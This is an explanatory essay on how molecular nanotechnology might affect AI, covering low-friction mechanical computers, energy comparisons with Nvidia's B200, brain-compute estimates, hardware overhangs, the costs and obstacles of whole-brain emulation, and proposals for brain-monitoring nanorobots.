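In *Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints*, Merkle, Freitas and colleagues (2018) proposed a mechanical computer made only of stiff links and joints that let them rotate. In a "lock", a bar connects two hinged frames so that moving either frame locks the other. They combine locks with a "balance", a bar that the clock pushes at its centre, so that if a lock holds one end still, the other end has to move. With locks and balances they designed NAND gates, memory and Fredkin gates. The parts always stay connected and hardly slide against each other, which keeps friction low.

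Merkle and colleagues calculated that a molecular joint operating at 100 megahertz would lose about 2.4×10⁻²⁷ joules per movement, and a complete lock about ten times as much. The estimate for the lock is roughly a hundred-thousandth of the Landauer limit, but it covers only friction in the joints and comes from an analysis of a small part of the structure. They acknowledge that attached links and neighbouring joints could change the drag, and that a real computer would have to avoid other losses too.

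Reducing the friction also makes the gates larger. The part of a gate for which they published an atomic structure has 120,695 atoms and fills about 6,000 cubic nanometres, several hundred times the volume of one of Drexler's crossings. By comparison, the carbon X that Cowie and colleagues made by mechanosynthesis has eighteen atoms.

A superconducting device has also been proposed as a way to get below the limit. In *Energy dissipation per gate operation of 10**-24 joules*, Merkle (1989) compared it with rod logic, which he then estimated would use about 10⁻²¹ joules per operation. The superconducting device would use 10⁻²⁴ joules at 4 kelvin. A refrigerator working between room temperature and 4 kelvin needs at least 74 joules of work to remove one joule of heat, but even with that minimum included, the device would have used less than a tenth as much energy as rod logic.

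### Comparison with an AI chip

An instruction is one step in a processor's program, such as adding two numbers, and may involve many gates. Makers of AI chips instead count single multiplications and additions, often of numbers only 16, 8 or 4 bits long, and one instruction on such a chip can perform thousands of them. A bit erasure is a physical event that may happen many times during either. Dividing one of these figures by another without stating the units can therefore give widely different answers.

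Nvidia rates its B200, an AI chip in wide use in 2025, at about 2.25×10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, with a power draw of about 1,000 watts. That is about 2.25×10¹² operations per second per watt.

| Event | Energy in joules | Compared with the Landauer limit | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at 300 K | 2.9×10⁻²¹ | 1 | Physical minimum |
| Moving one lock in the link-and-joint design | about 2.4×10⁻²⁶ | about 1/100,000 | Calculated friction only, Merkle and colleagues |
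| One cycle of one rod-logic gate | 1.3×10⁻²³ | about 1/200 | Calculated for a design, Freitas |
| One operation on Drexler's benchmark processor | 6×10⁻¹⁷ | about 20,000 | Calculated for a design, Freitas |
| One 16-bit operation on a B200 | 4.4×10⁻¹³ | about 150 million | Nvidia's ratings |

If one of Drexler's instructions counts as one of Nvidia's 16-bit operations, his 10¹⁶ figure makes the nanocomputer about 4,400 times as efficient as Nvidia's chip. With 4-bit numbers, which many AI models can use, the chip is four times faster and the advantage falls to about 1,100. But Drexler's benchmark is a general-purpose processor with a million gates. A molecular machine that only multiplied might need just several thousand, and could perhaps be another hundred times more efficient. A 10,000-fold advantage is a reasonable round estimate, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either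 direction even if the design works as calculated.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the computation used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, a 10,000-fold gain equals a little under six years of growth. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, also counts better algorithms as extra computation. Its paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* therefore puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, so the same gain equals four years of growth.

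This comparison overstates the progress of ordinary chips, because much of the growth in training computation came from buying more of them, and nobody can increase spending at that rate for long. Epoch AI estimates that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips improves by about 40% a year. At that rate a 10,000-fold gain would take 27 years, if conventional electronics could achieve it at all. Drexler's computer would therefore be a very large advance in efficiency, but AI developers have been getting increases in training computation of the same size every six years or so by other means.

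### How much computing a brain does

People who forecast machine intelligence from computing power usually compare that power with the brain's. Bostrom multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, and got about 10¹⁷ operations per second. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the retina with robot vision programs that detect edges, scaled the result up to the whole brain, and got 10¹⁴.

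In his 2005 postscript, Bostrom added a much higher estimate of 2×10¹⁹ operations per second for the entire brain. He based it on the Blue Brain project, which planned to simulate 10,000 neurons in detail on a computer performing 2.28×10¹³ operations per second. Scaling that up to his own count of 10¹¹ neurons gives about 2×10²⁰, ten times his estimate.

These figures differ so much partly because they are estimates of different things. Moravec estimated the computing power needed to get the same results as the brain with any program that works, while Blue Brain's planners wanted to simulate the electrical activity inside each cell. Moravec's kind of estimate is the relevant one for machine intelligence. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough, given the right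 software, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ are needed at less than 10%. Drexler's cubic-centimetre computer could do the work of ten million brains on Moravec's estimate, but only about five on the highest version of the Blue Brain figure.

Ordinary hardware has already passed several of these estimates. A single B200 runs at about twenty times Moravec's estimate. AI companies now run clusters of 100,000 chips or more, and 100,000 B200s would reach about 2×10²⁰ operations per second at their rated speed.

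Bostrom expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁴ operations per second between 2004 and 2008, and 10¹⁷ between 2015 and 2024. Both forecasts came true, the first by 2005 and the second in 2018. He was less accurate about software, doubting that backpropagation, a method that adjusts each connection in an artificial network according to its share of an error, would work beyond networks of a few thousand neurons. Developers have since used it to train today's large AI models, which have billions of connections. The success of these models is decent evidence for one form of the argument, since more hardware did produce much more capable systems without anyone first discovering how the brain learns. But these systems also needed good training methods, and Bostrom suggested in 2009 that better architectures and learning algorithms might matter more than processing power.

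### Hardware that arrives before the software

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examined a common version of the hardware argument, in which cheap brain-scale computing appears within several decades and the software follows within another two decades. They considered what would happen if the software took much longer. In *Why early singularities are softer*, a summary of their talk, Sandberg (2010) reported only a weak link between hardware and AI performance in many fields. Since 1970, computers had become a billion times more powerful and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. He suspected that progress in AI was held up by the need for rare insights and for experiments that had to be done in sequence. He thought ten thousand people working for one year probably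 couldn't achieve more than a thousand people working for ten years.

If developers find the software for human-level AI early, the first such system will probably use nearly all the hardware they can afford. They won't be able to run many copies, and how fast they can get more machines will limit further progress. If they find it decades after the hardware became powerful enough, they can immediately run a great many copies, or a few very fast ones. AI researchers call this surplus computing power a hardware overhang. Shulman and Sandberg concluded that pessimists about software should expect superintelligence to arrive late but very suddenly, and that it is hard to argue coherently for a late and gradual arrival.

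Yudkowsky used similar reasoning about nanocomputers and emulated brains. He thought the first emulations would give their owners no special advantage if they ran on ordinary computers at a hundredth of human speed, but that they might run at ten thousand times human speed if nanocomputers already existed.

Today's AI development looks more like the case without a surplus, because the leading developers compete for chips and use them as soon as they can. One participant in *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, another part of the online reading guide to Bostrom's book, argued that hardware overhangs are one-off events and that people have probably used them up already.

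Nanocomputers could create a new overhang, this time for software that already works. How suddenly it appeared would depend on how fast nanocomputers could be manufactured. If factories took ten years to increase the world's computing power 10,000-fold, the average growth would be about 2.5-fold a year, which is slower than the recent growth in training computation. A sudden overhang would therefore require nanofactories that multiply quickly, as well as nanocomputers.

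### What 10,000 times more computing would buy

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that the case for an intelligence explosion rests on assumptions about growth without enough support. According to a summary of the paper, he points out that exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. If each tenfold increase produces the same gain, Drexler's computers would produce four such gains.

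But each tenfold increase in computation can bring a large improvement. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took roughly 10,000 times as much computation to train as GPT-2 did four years earlier, which amounts to four tenfold increases. GPT-2's stories often became incoherent within a page, while GPT-4 passed difficult professional exams. Better data and methods account for some of that improvement.

Even with Drexler's computers, repeating the evolutionary search that produced the human brain would take an impractical amount of energy. Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) gives a central estimate of about 10⁴¹ operations for that search. At 10¹⁶ instructions per joule (equivalently, per second per watt), Drexler's computers would need 10²⁵ joules, which is some 16,000 years of humanity's energy use at the current rate of about 6×10²⁰ joules a year. A more efficient search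 would need much less, but someone would have to design it.

Larger learning systems are a more realistic use, but they would soon run short of data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) found that developers get the best results by increasing a model's size and its training text in equal proportion. The computation needed grows roughly with the product of the two, so 10,000 times more computation calls for a model 100 times larger and 100 times more text. Meta trained the largest version of its Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A hundred times more would be 1,500 trillion tokens, but *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion.

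Developers can get around some of this shortage by letting models practise on problems whose answers a computer can check, as in mathematics and programming. Computation then produces the training data, so cheaper computation helps directly, but it helps much less where nobody can check an answer quickly.

Nanocomputers would probably help AI most by greatly reducing the energy needed for work that developers already know how to do. A training run of 5×10²⁶ operations, about the size of the largest in 2025, would take about 60 million kilowatt-hours on B200s running at their full rated speed. With the efficiency Drexler estimated for nanocomputers, it would take about 14,000 kilowatt-hours, not much more than an American household uses in a year. A university department could repeat the run, and a large company could run thousands of variations at once.

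Denser computers would ease one of the main limits on AI research, because most AI experiments consist of training and testing programs. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses an economic model in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about thirtyfold without more computing power. In such a model, the limit rises in proportion to computing power, so 10,000 times more computing power would nearly remove it. Denser computers would also let a trained AI system work on a problem for much longer or run in many more copies.

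Research outside computing would benefit less. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay asked whether faster minds would get results from the Large Hadron Collider any sooner. For most such experiments, researchers would still have to build the apparatus and wait for the measurements.

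## Scanning and emulating a human brain

Whole-brain emulation might produce a human-level machine mind without anyone discovering how intelligence works or why a piece of cortex is organised as it is, because it would copy a brain that is already intelligent. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that grew out of an Oxford workshop, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) argued that this needs a database of the brain's parts and connections, and the local rules by which each part changes from one moment to the next.

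Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, use "emulation" only for a model that produces a brain's outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. They contrast this with a language model trained on someone's diary, which might imitate the writer very well but would probably make up a childhood memory if asked about one that wasn't in the diary. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

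Emulating a human brain would take six stages. Technicians would preserve the brain, scan it, trace the neurons and synapses in the images, work out how each one behaves, run the model, and check it against real behaviour. Advocates of nanotechnology hoped it would help mostly with the scan and with the computer that runs the model.

### Preserving the brain

Nearly every scan detailed enough to show synapses starts with a dead brain. Technicians treat it with chemicals that hold its structure in place. For electron microscopy, they then stain the cell membranes with heavy metals such as osmium and embed the tissue in hard plastic. Later stages can't recover any information this treatment destroys, and any recordings of the living brain must be made beforehand.

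None of this requires nanotechnology, but Ralph Merkle has proposed using it to rescue badly preserved brains. *Revival of Alcor Patients* (Merkle, 2018) concerns people whom the cryonics organisation Alcor keeps in liquid nitrogen. Nanorobots about 2 micrometres wide, which are still only a proposal, would tunnel through the blood vessels of the frozen tissue and repair it. For the worst cases, Merkle preferred to record the position of every atom and use software to infer what the undamaged brain had looked like. He first made a detailed case for molecular repair in a 1989 article, which Fahy (1991) described in *Molecular Repair of the Brain* as a series of logical and mathematical arguments.

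### Scanning with microscopes

The finest nerve fibres are about 40 nanometres across. Hayworth (2012) reported that researchers who cut tissue into slices 50 nanometres thick had trouble following these fibres over long distances. A light microscope normally can't separate details closer than about 200 nanometres. Electron microscopes can, but they image very little tissue at a time.

Merkle's *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures* (1989) proposed scanning a whole human brain with electron microscopes, assuming steady technological improvement but no breakthroughs. The brain would be cut into 70,000 slices, each a micrometre thick, and imaged in enough detail to distinguish points 10 nanometres apart. That makes about 1.3×10²¹ voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. A thousand microscopes at half a million dollars each would finish in three years. Merkle expected that within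 one to two decades, or by 2009 at the latest, the whole project would cost less than a billion dollars.

Sandberg and Bostrom's figures from 2008 help explain why it didn't happen. At their resolution, a block of just 10 cubic millimetres contains 8×10¹⁵ voxels. The microscopes that image the face of a block and then shave it away handled about 100,000 voxels per second, so one microscope would have needed some 2,000 years to image the block. A faster method would have needed 200 years. Very tentatively, they imagined a thousand microscopes with a thousand beams each, and calculated that these could image a human brain in under four years if only a tenth of it needed the highest resolution.

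By 2025 researchers had complete connectomes only for small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues count about ten for the worm *C. elegans*, which has roughly 300 neurons. Researchers have also completed connectomes of the fruit fly larva, an adult female fly's brain and an adult male fly's whole central nervous system. An adult fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons. Several groups have imaged the entire brain of a zebrafish larva and are still correcting the tracing. The largest mapped piece of mouse brain is one cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The largest mapped piece of human brain is about the same size, which is less than a millionth of the whole. People have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells.

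A newer method, expansion microscopy, enlarges the tissue. Researchers fill it with a polymer like the absorbent material in nappies, then make the polymer swell. When the tissue reaches twenty times its original width, details that were 20 nanometres apart are 400 nanometres apart, and an ordinary light microscope can separate them. Researchers can also attach fluorescent labels to particular proteins, whereas an electron microscope produces only shades of grey. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) suggests that scanning a whole mouse brain may be feasible in the near future, but that scanning a human brain is much further off.

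### Nanodisassembly

The most thorough scan would take the brain apart atom by atom, or molecule by molecule, and record the type and position of each. Sandberg and Bostrom called this nanodisassembly. Their roadmap cited a 1994 proposal by Merkle to divide the brain into 3.2×10¹⁵ cubes, each 0.4 micrometres wide, and have a tiny device dismantle each cube over three years. The figures as the roadmap gives them are inconsistent. That many cubes would fill only about 200 cubic centimetres, but a human brain occupies about 1,350 and would need about 2×10¹⁶ cubes.

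A cube of that size contains about six billion atoms, so a device would have to remove and identify around 70 per second, far fewer than Drexler's designs would handle. Building so many devices would be hard, and so would making them handle the variety of molecules in a brain. Blue and colleagues' redesigned tool removed atoms reliably, but these were always silicon atoms in a crystal whose structure the researchers already knew. A disassembler in a brain might encounter a water molecule, then a fat, then one end of a folded protein tangled with several others.

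Sandberg and Bostrom thought that large molecules probably couldn't be removed intact. Breaking them into atoms would simplify identification, but it could leave reactive fragments that rearrange before the device has recorded them. The tissue would also have to be very cold to stop molecules moving. They concluded that nanodisassembly would probably need considerably more complex technology than atomically precise assembly, and that mature nanofactories would have to exist first to make the equipment. They expected the first emulations to come from sliced brains.

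Merkle's 2018 article describes a different scanner, an array of microscope tips 100 nanometres apart. Each tip would scan its own square in a tenth of a second, taking a reading every 0.1 nanometres, and then move 1 nanometre deeper. At that rate the array would descend about a millimetre a day and scan a brain 100 millimetres thick in about 100 days. The array would need roughly a trillion tips. The time estimate is optimistic, because a layer 1 nanometre thick is several atoms deep, and a tip that reads only the surface would miss most of them. If each pass went 0.1 nanometres deeper instead, the scan would take more than three years.

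### Tracing neurons, and the cost

After imaging, software follows each cell's membrane from one image to the next, and people correct its mistakes. It sometimes breaks one neuron into several pieces or joins parts of different neurons. Schons, the project lead of the 2025 report, says in the essay *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that checking a fruit fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes. A mouse neuron, which is much larger and more branched, can take 40 hours or more.

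This labour used to dominate the budget. Schons cites a 2023 report from the Wellcome Trust, a British medical research charity, on mapping all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain. Imaging would cost $200–300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Human proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion. Imaging was therefore only 1% to 4% of the total, so even a free scanner would barely have reduced the total unless its images were also much easier to trace.

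AI has since cut the cost of proofreading, the larger expense. In 2025 Google Research released PATHFINDER, which uses a neural network trained on thousands of verified neurons to reject joins that don't look biologically plausible. Schons reports that it reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. If that held across a whole mouse brain, Wellcome's figure for proofreading would fall to about $90–260 million, and imaging would make up between two-fifths and three-quarters of the remaining cost. The non-profit E11 Bio is trying to make neurons easier to tell apart by giving each one its own combination of proteins, which antibodies then stain in different colours.

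Because proofreading has become cheaper, nanotechnology that made scanning cheap would now save a larger share of the cost than it would have in 2023. The total cost for a human brain is still enormous. The table multiplies several costs per neuron by the 86 billion neurons in a human brain.

| Basis | Cost per neuron | Cost for 86 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|
| First worm connectome, 1986 | $16,500 | $1,400 trillion |
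| Proofreading alone, rodents | about $1,000 | $86 trillion |
| Recent small-animal projects | about $100 | $8.6 trillion |
| Schons's extrapolation for a first human connectome | about $1.20 | about $100 billion |
| Target for a human connectome costing about $1 billion | $0.01 | $0.9 billion |

The cost per neuron of mapping a brain has fallen by a factor of 165 in about forty years. It would have to fall by another factor of 10,000 from the small-animal figure for a human map to cost a billion dollars. A mouse map would cost a billion dollars at $10 per neuron.

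Schons's $100 billion estimate assumes that proofreading becomes almost automatic while microscopes and storage stay at today's prices. But he guesses that a first human emulation, including the map, might cost tens of billions of dollars by the late 2040s, so he presumably expects equipment to get considerably cheaper. He says the cost could easily be ten times higher and the date 20 to 50 years later. He doubts that AI will speed up every stage, because much of the work is handling tissue, and chemistry limits how fast that can go.

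Nanofactories could certainly make microscopes and storage cheaper, and scanning a human brain would need a lot of storage. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a whole brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes), though the website for their report, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, gives half that. To reduce the storage needed, Merkle proposed in 1989 to analyse the images as they arrived and keep only a "stick figure" of each neuron, with its branches, its synapses and their estimated strengths. He estimated that this would take about 10¹⁷ bits, or 12,500 terabytes.

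A molecular scan would make the problem about a million times worse, since it replaces each 10-nanometre voxel with a million smaller ones. Merkle's plan for processing such a scan assumes computers that perform at least 10²¹ operations per joule. That is 100,000 times the efficiency Drexler claimed for his nanocomputer, if we count the two kinds of operation as equal.

### Why a map may not determine behaviour

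A wiring diagram can't run until somebody gives each neuron some numbers. One of the simplest models, the integrate-and-fire neuron, follows the equation

τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + Σ wᵢsᵢ(t)

Here V is the neuron's voltage and V₀ is its resting voltage. The time constant τ determines how quickly the voltage returns to rest, sᵢ(t) is the signal arriving at synapse i, and wᵢ is the strength of that synapse. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V resets. A connectome lists the synapses but provides only indirect evidence of their strengths, the time constant and the threshold.

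Two neurons could look alike under an electron microscope and still respond differently to the same signals, because the strength of a synapse depends partly on receptors and channels that the image doesn't identify. Suppose a neuron fires when its voltage rises 15 millivolts above rest, and ten signals arrive together. The neuron fires if each signal raises the voltage by 2 millivolts, but not if each raises it by 1. Hormones and other chemicals also change these voltages while the brain is working.

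Researchers can estimate a model's parameters by recording living neurons and adjusting the model until it matches the recordings. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that the shortage of such data limits today's models more fundamentally than hardware does. Nobody has recorded 90% of an animal's neurons at once with single-cell resolution. The best recordings cover about half the neurons of the worm and about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain, usually for minutes or hours and too slowly to catch individual spikes. In mice, researchers can record about a million neurons some 20 times per second, or about 20 million measurements per second. Schons estimates that a complete recording would need 14 billion measurements per second for a mouse and 17 trillion for a human.

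The worm is good evidence for this diagnosis. Biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986, and a single chip from that decade could have run about 2,000 simple model neurons, several times as many as the worm has. Yet no one has convincingly emulated the worm. According to Schons, the main obstacle to recording all its neurons is that a crawling worm moves its head too quickly and bends into too many shapes for current software to follow.

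More recordings alone might not solve the problem. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Prinz, Bucher and Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-neuron circuit from the crustacean nervous system. Widely different combinations of synapse strengths and neuron properties produced almost identical rhythms. Someone who only recorded the circuit's activity could infer the wrong strengths and properties, and might not find out until conditions changed. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want experimenters to disturb circuits as well as record them, by switching chosen neurons on or off with light and measuring how the others respond.

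### Could a molecular scan supply the missing numbers?

The 2010 blog post *David Matthewman on the Whole Brain Emulation roadmap* quoted two objections to Sandberg and Bostrom's plan. The first was that the wavelength of the scanning medium limits the resolution of a whole-brain image. Expansion microscopy has since made it possible to get around this limit for light. The second was that the roadmap offered no way to discern the state of the neurons, an objection that still applies to scans of dead tissue.

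Merkle had offered a reply in 1989. Particular molecules govern how a neuron behaves, so a scan showing where those molecules are should reveal how the neuron would have behaved. He pointed out that the pufferfish poison tetrodotoxin binds tightly to the sodium channels that let a neuron fire, so a stain made from it would show which stretches of membrane can produce a spike. A synapse's shape also gives some information about its function. Synapses in the cortex come in two visibly different types, and in every case studied by then, one type excited the next neuron and the other inhibited it. Researchers had also found that training a sea snail changed the appearance of its synapses as well as their strength.

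In Sandberg and Bostrom's analysis, the value of a molecular scan depends on how much detail an emulation needs. If the electrical behaviour and connections of cells are enough, microscopes had already reached the required resolution by 2008, and the remaining work was to handle more tissue. If an emulation needs finer detail, sharper images won't help much, and researchers will have to map proteins and possibly their chemical states. Expansion microscopy can already label some proteins. Nanodisassembly would in principle record all of them, which is a much better reason to want it than mapping the brain's wiring.

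Even with a perfect list of a brain's molecules, neuroscientists would still need to know how each kind of channel behaves, how neighbouring proteins affect it, and what each small chemical modification does. They would also need the rules by which synapses change during learning, because a scan captures the brain at only one moment. They would have to learn all this from living cells, though perhaps not from the brain being emulated. If each kind of channel behaves the same way in everybody, researchers could work out the rules once and apply them to any scan.

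Some evidence suggests that a model can do without many of these measurements. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen and colleagues built a network from the connections among 64 cell types in the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. They estimated the unknown properties of the neurons and synapses by training the network to detect motion. The model's activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. This worked because biologists knew the circuit's task, which nobody could specify as precisely for most of the human cortex.

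Settling the matter would take a recording and a scan of the same animal's brain. Researchers would record nearly all the neurons in a zebrafish larva while it behaved and while they switched selected cells on and off. They would then preserve the brain and map it with molecular labels. Two models, using rules learned from other fish, would predict the larva's neural activity, one from the wiring alone and the other from the wiring and the labels. If the labelled model did much better on responses not used to fit either model, and its errors were close to the natural variation between repeated trials, Merkle's reply would look right, at least for small fish. If both models did badly, either the scan would be missing something important or the rules would be wrong.

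Part of this experiment is under way. Researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded the activity of about 70,000 neurons in one zebrafish larva, then imaged the same brain with an electron microscope. In 2025 they released the recordings as a test for models that predict neural activity, and expected to finish the connectome in 2026. The work has cost more than $10 million since 2019. Because electron microscopy gives little molecular information, researchers can use this dataset to test what the wiring contributes but can't fully test what the labels would add.

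### Running the model

Running a human brain model with simple neurons is no longer far beyond existing hardware. According to an estimate on the 2025 report's website, such a model would need about 10¹⁹ operations per second and one to three petabytes of memory (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes). Large AI clusters already exceed that speed. The main difficulty is moving data between memory and processors, and between chips.

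In 2024 researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, the type of chip AI companies use. The simulation covered about five minutes of brain time at 1/120 of normal speed, and the chips spent much of their time waiting for data. The researchers guessed the connections from an MRI scan, which is far too coarse to show individual cells, and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth as many as in a real brain. The simulation showed that a computer can hold that many model neurons, but it wasn't a copy of anyone's brain.

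Denser computers would matter much more if an emulation had to follow individual molecules. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) generated 100,000 possible futures to see which requirement for emulation would be met last. Computing hardware came last in 56% of the futures in which emulation succeeded, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. With a different set of historical data on computer prices, neuroscience came last in 51%, hardware in 32% and scanning in 17%. He warned that the results largely reflect his own guesses, and how much they changed with the price data supports this.

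Still, scanning was the least common bottleneck in both versions, so a nanotechnological scanner would have made emulation arrive earlier in at most about a sixth of Sandberg's scenarios. Nanocomputers would have helped in more of them. When neuroscience was the last requirement to be met, the wait often left a large hardware overhang.

### Checking it against a fly

The best-known model of an entire brain built from a finished connectome is a fruit fly model with integrate-and-fire neurons, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley published in 2024. They sent artificial sugar signals into the model's taste neurons and let the activity spread through the fly's actual wiring. Although the model was built mostly from wiring, the resulting pattern resembled recordings from real flies reasonably well, and the model correctly predicted some of the neurons involved in feeding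 and grooming.

But the model reproduces little beyond two simple responses, and most of its neurons stayed silent during the feeding test. It doesn't learn, fly, court or sing, as a real fly does. Connecting such a model to a simulated body can make it look more complete, because separate software can control the walking. Any claim from 2026 to have emulated or uploaded a fly therefore depends on how much of the behaviour comes from the brain model itself. Schons wrote that year that no existing model contained all the components he considers necessary, which include hormones, some non-neuronal cells and wiring that changes with experience. He estimated that a well-validated emulation of a brain this small was three to eight years away.

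He also expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many animals or people. That would disappoint anyone hoping to survive as an upload, but it matters much less for machine intelligence, because a generic human emulation that could learn and do research would be useful even without any particular person's memories.

### Replacing a brain piece by piece

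In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec imagined a procedure that combines nearly all the stages. A robot surgeon with microscopic instruments opens the skull of a conscious patient, measures the top layer of brain cells and writes a program that imitates them. It compares the program's signals with those of the living cells and corrects any differences. The patient can then press a button that lets the program take over from that layer. If the patient notices no change, the surgeon removes the cells and starts on the next layer. Others have described a version that replaces one neuron at a time. Sandberg and Bostrom classed Moravec's procedure as a form of nanodisassembly, done on a slightly larger scale and on an unpreserved brain.

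Replacing neurons one by one in a living brain has an advantage over scanning a dead one, because the surgeon can see what the cells do and test each replacement against them. This would provide the data that today's models lack. But the test might miss errors that the patient doesn't notice, such as a small loss of memory or a fault in how synapses change over weeks, and thousands of these could add up. The procedure would also be slow unless many instruments worked at once. Replacing 86 billion neurons at one per second would take about 2,700 years.

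Keeping the original brain would require a scan that does no damage, and Merkle wrote in 2018 that nobody had published a detailed proposal for such a scan of a whole human brain at the molecular level. Moravec's surgeon could work without one, but it would need instruments that can record from every neuron in a living brain and send signals back. Nanorobots are usually suggested for this, and if they could do it, they would be useful well before anyone removed any brain cells.

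## Nanodevices inside a living brain

Nuno Martins, Robert Freitas and several colleagues have worked out the most detailed plan for recording from every cell of a living brain, in papers published since 2012. They assume that nanofactories exist and can make trillions of nanorobots from diamond-like material. Even then, the robots would have to reach their cells, fit inside them, stay cool and send their data out of the head. The papers give enough sizes and rates to check these steps with simple arithmetic, and several are close to or over the limit.

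### Three kinds of nanorobot

Martins, Erlhagen and Freitas divided the work of monitoring the brain among three kinds of robot in *Human Connectome Mapping and Monitoring Using Neuronanorobots*. An endoneurobot would sit inside each of the brain's 86 billion neurons, at the start of the axon, the long fibre that carries the neuron's signals. These signals are brief electrical pulses, called spikes, which usually begin there. A gliabot would sit inside each of the 85 billion or so glial cells, which support the neurons, and would help to relay data. Synaptobots would monitor the brain's 242 trillion synapses. In *Human Brain/Cloud Interface*, Martins, Angelica and colleagues (2019) gave endoneurobots and gliabots a volume of 10 cubic micrometres each and synaptobots 0.5. For comparison, a red blood cell has a volume of about 90 cubic micrometres.

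Medical staff would inject the robots into the bloodstream. Capillaries in the brain are typically about 40 micrometres apart, so every neuron is within two or three cells of a capillary. To leave the capillary, a robot would have to cross the blood-brain barrier, a layer of tightly joined cells that keeps most substances in the blood out of the brain. Martins and colleagues suggest that robots could look for gaps, some reportedly half a micrometre wide, or push between the cells as white blood cells do. White blood cells are much larger than these robots, but the barrier's cells actively help them through and reseal behind them. A diamond robot would need the same help.

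A transport robot of about 20 cubic micrometres would carry 24 synaptobots at a time into a neuron's cell body. A trillion transporters making ten trips each would deliver the full set of about 2,800 synaptobots per neuron. Each synaptobot would then crawl along an axon or a dendrite (a branch that receives signals) at up to 1 micrometre per second, about as fast as a neuron moves its own internal parts. It would take more than a day to reach a synapse 10 centimetres away.

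The last stretch of the journey is the least convincing. A cube-shaped robot of 0.5 cubic micrometres would be about 0.8 micrometres wide. In the bundle that joins the two halves of the brain, the average axon is 0.73 micrometres across and the thinnest are 0.16. The robot could be longer and thinner, but in a fibre 40 nanometres across, the finest kind, it would have to be 400 micrometres long. Many synapses also have a small bulb on the receiving side, usually with a volume well under half a cubic micrometre, so the robot would not fit inside. It seems optimistic of Martins and colleagues to expect only a small percentage of synaptobots to have trouble. They say these might have to travel between cells instead.

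### Detecting a spike

*Action Potential Monitoring Using Neuronanorobots* (Martins, Erlhagen and Freitas, 2015) analyses how a nanorobot could detect a neuron's spikes. During a spike, sodium ions rush into the neuron and potassium ions rush out, but the sodium concentration in a typical cell body rises by only about 0.03%. To detect this change within a tenth of a millisecond, a chemical sensor would need a radius of at least 3.9 micrometres, making it larger than the whole robot. A heat sensor would be too slow.

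They chose to measure the electric field instead. Their sensor is a transistor in which a carbon nanotube carries a current, and the voltage around the nanotube changes how easily the current flows. It would take a reading every 0.1 milliseconds, often enough to trace the shape of a spike that lasts about one millisecond. Each sensor, including its power supply and housing but not its data processing, would fill a cube 15 nanometres wide (3,375 cubic nanometres).

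Researchers have shown that transistors made from tiny wires can record from inside living cells. The smallest tested version that Martins and colleagues cite had a probe 40 nanometres wide and 50 long, and its other parts stayed outside the cell. The probe alone had nearly twenty times the volume of the complete sensor they propose. The proteins that let ions through the membrane drift within it, and the cell replaces them every few hours. An endoneurobot would therefore carry about a hundred sensors and might have to reposition itself several times a day.

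### Where the data rate comes from

Martins, Erlhagen and Freitas (2012), in *Non-Destructive Whole-Brain Monitoring Using Nanorobots*, estimated how much data all these sensors would produce. They sorted neurons into three types and assigned each an average firing rate: 7.5 spikes per second for regular-spiking neurons, 30 for bursting neurons and 50 for fast-spiking ones. They took the cortex to contain 54%, 43% and 3% of these types, which gives an average rate of

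0.54 × 7.5 + 0.43 × 30 + 0.03 × 50 ≈ 18.5 spikes per second.

The cortex has about 1.64×10¹⁴ synapses. If each handles 18.5 spikes per second, the total is 3.03×10¹⁵ spikes per second. Including the other regions raises the totals to 2.42×10¹⁴ synapses and 4.31×10¹⁵ spikes per second.

To convert spikes into bits, they estimated that the timing of a spike carries between 2.8 and 5 bits, depending on how fast the neuron fires. They multiplied this by 3.5 because an earlier experiment had suggested that a spike's timing and exact shape together carry three to four times as much information as timing alone. The result is 5.52×10¹⁶ bits per second, or about 13 bits per spike.

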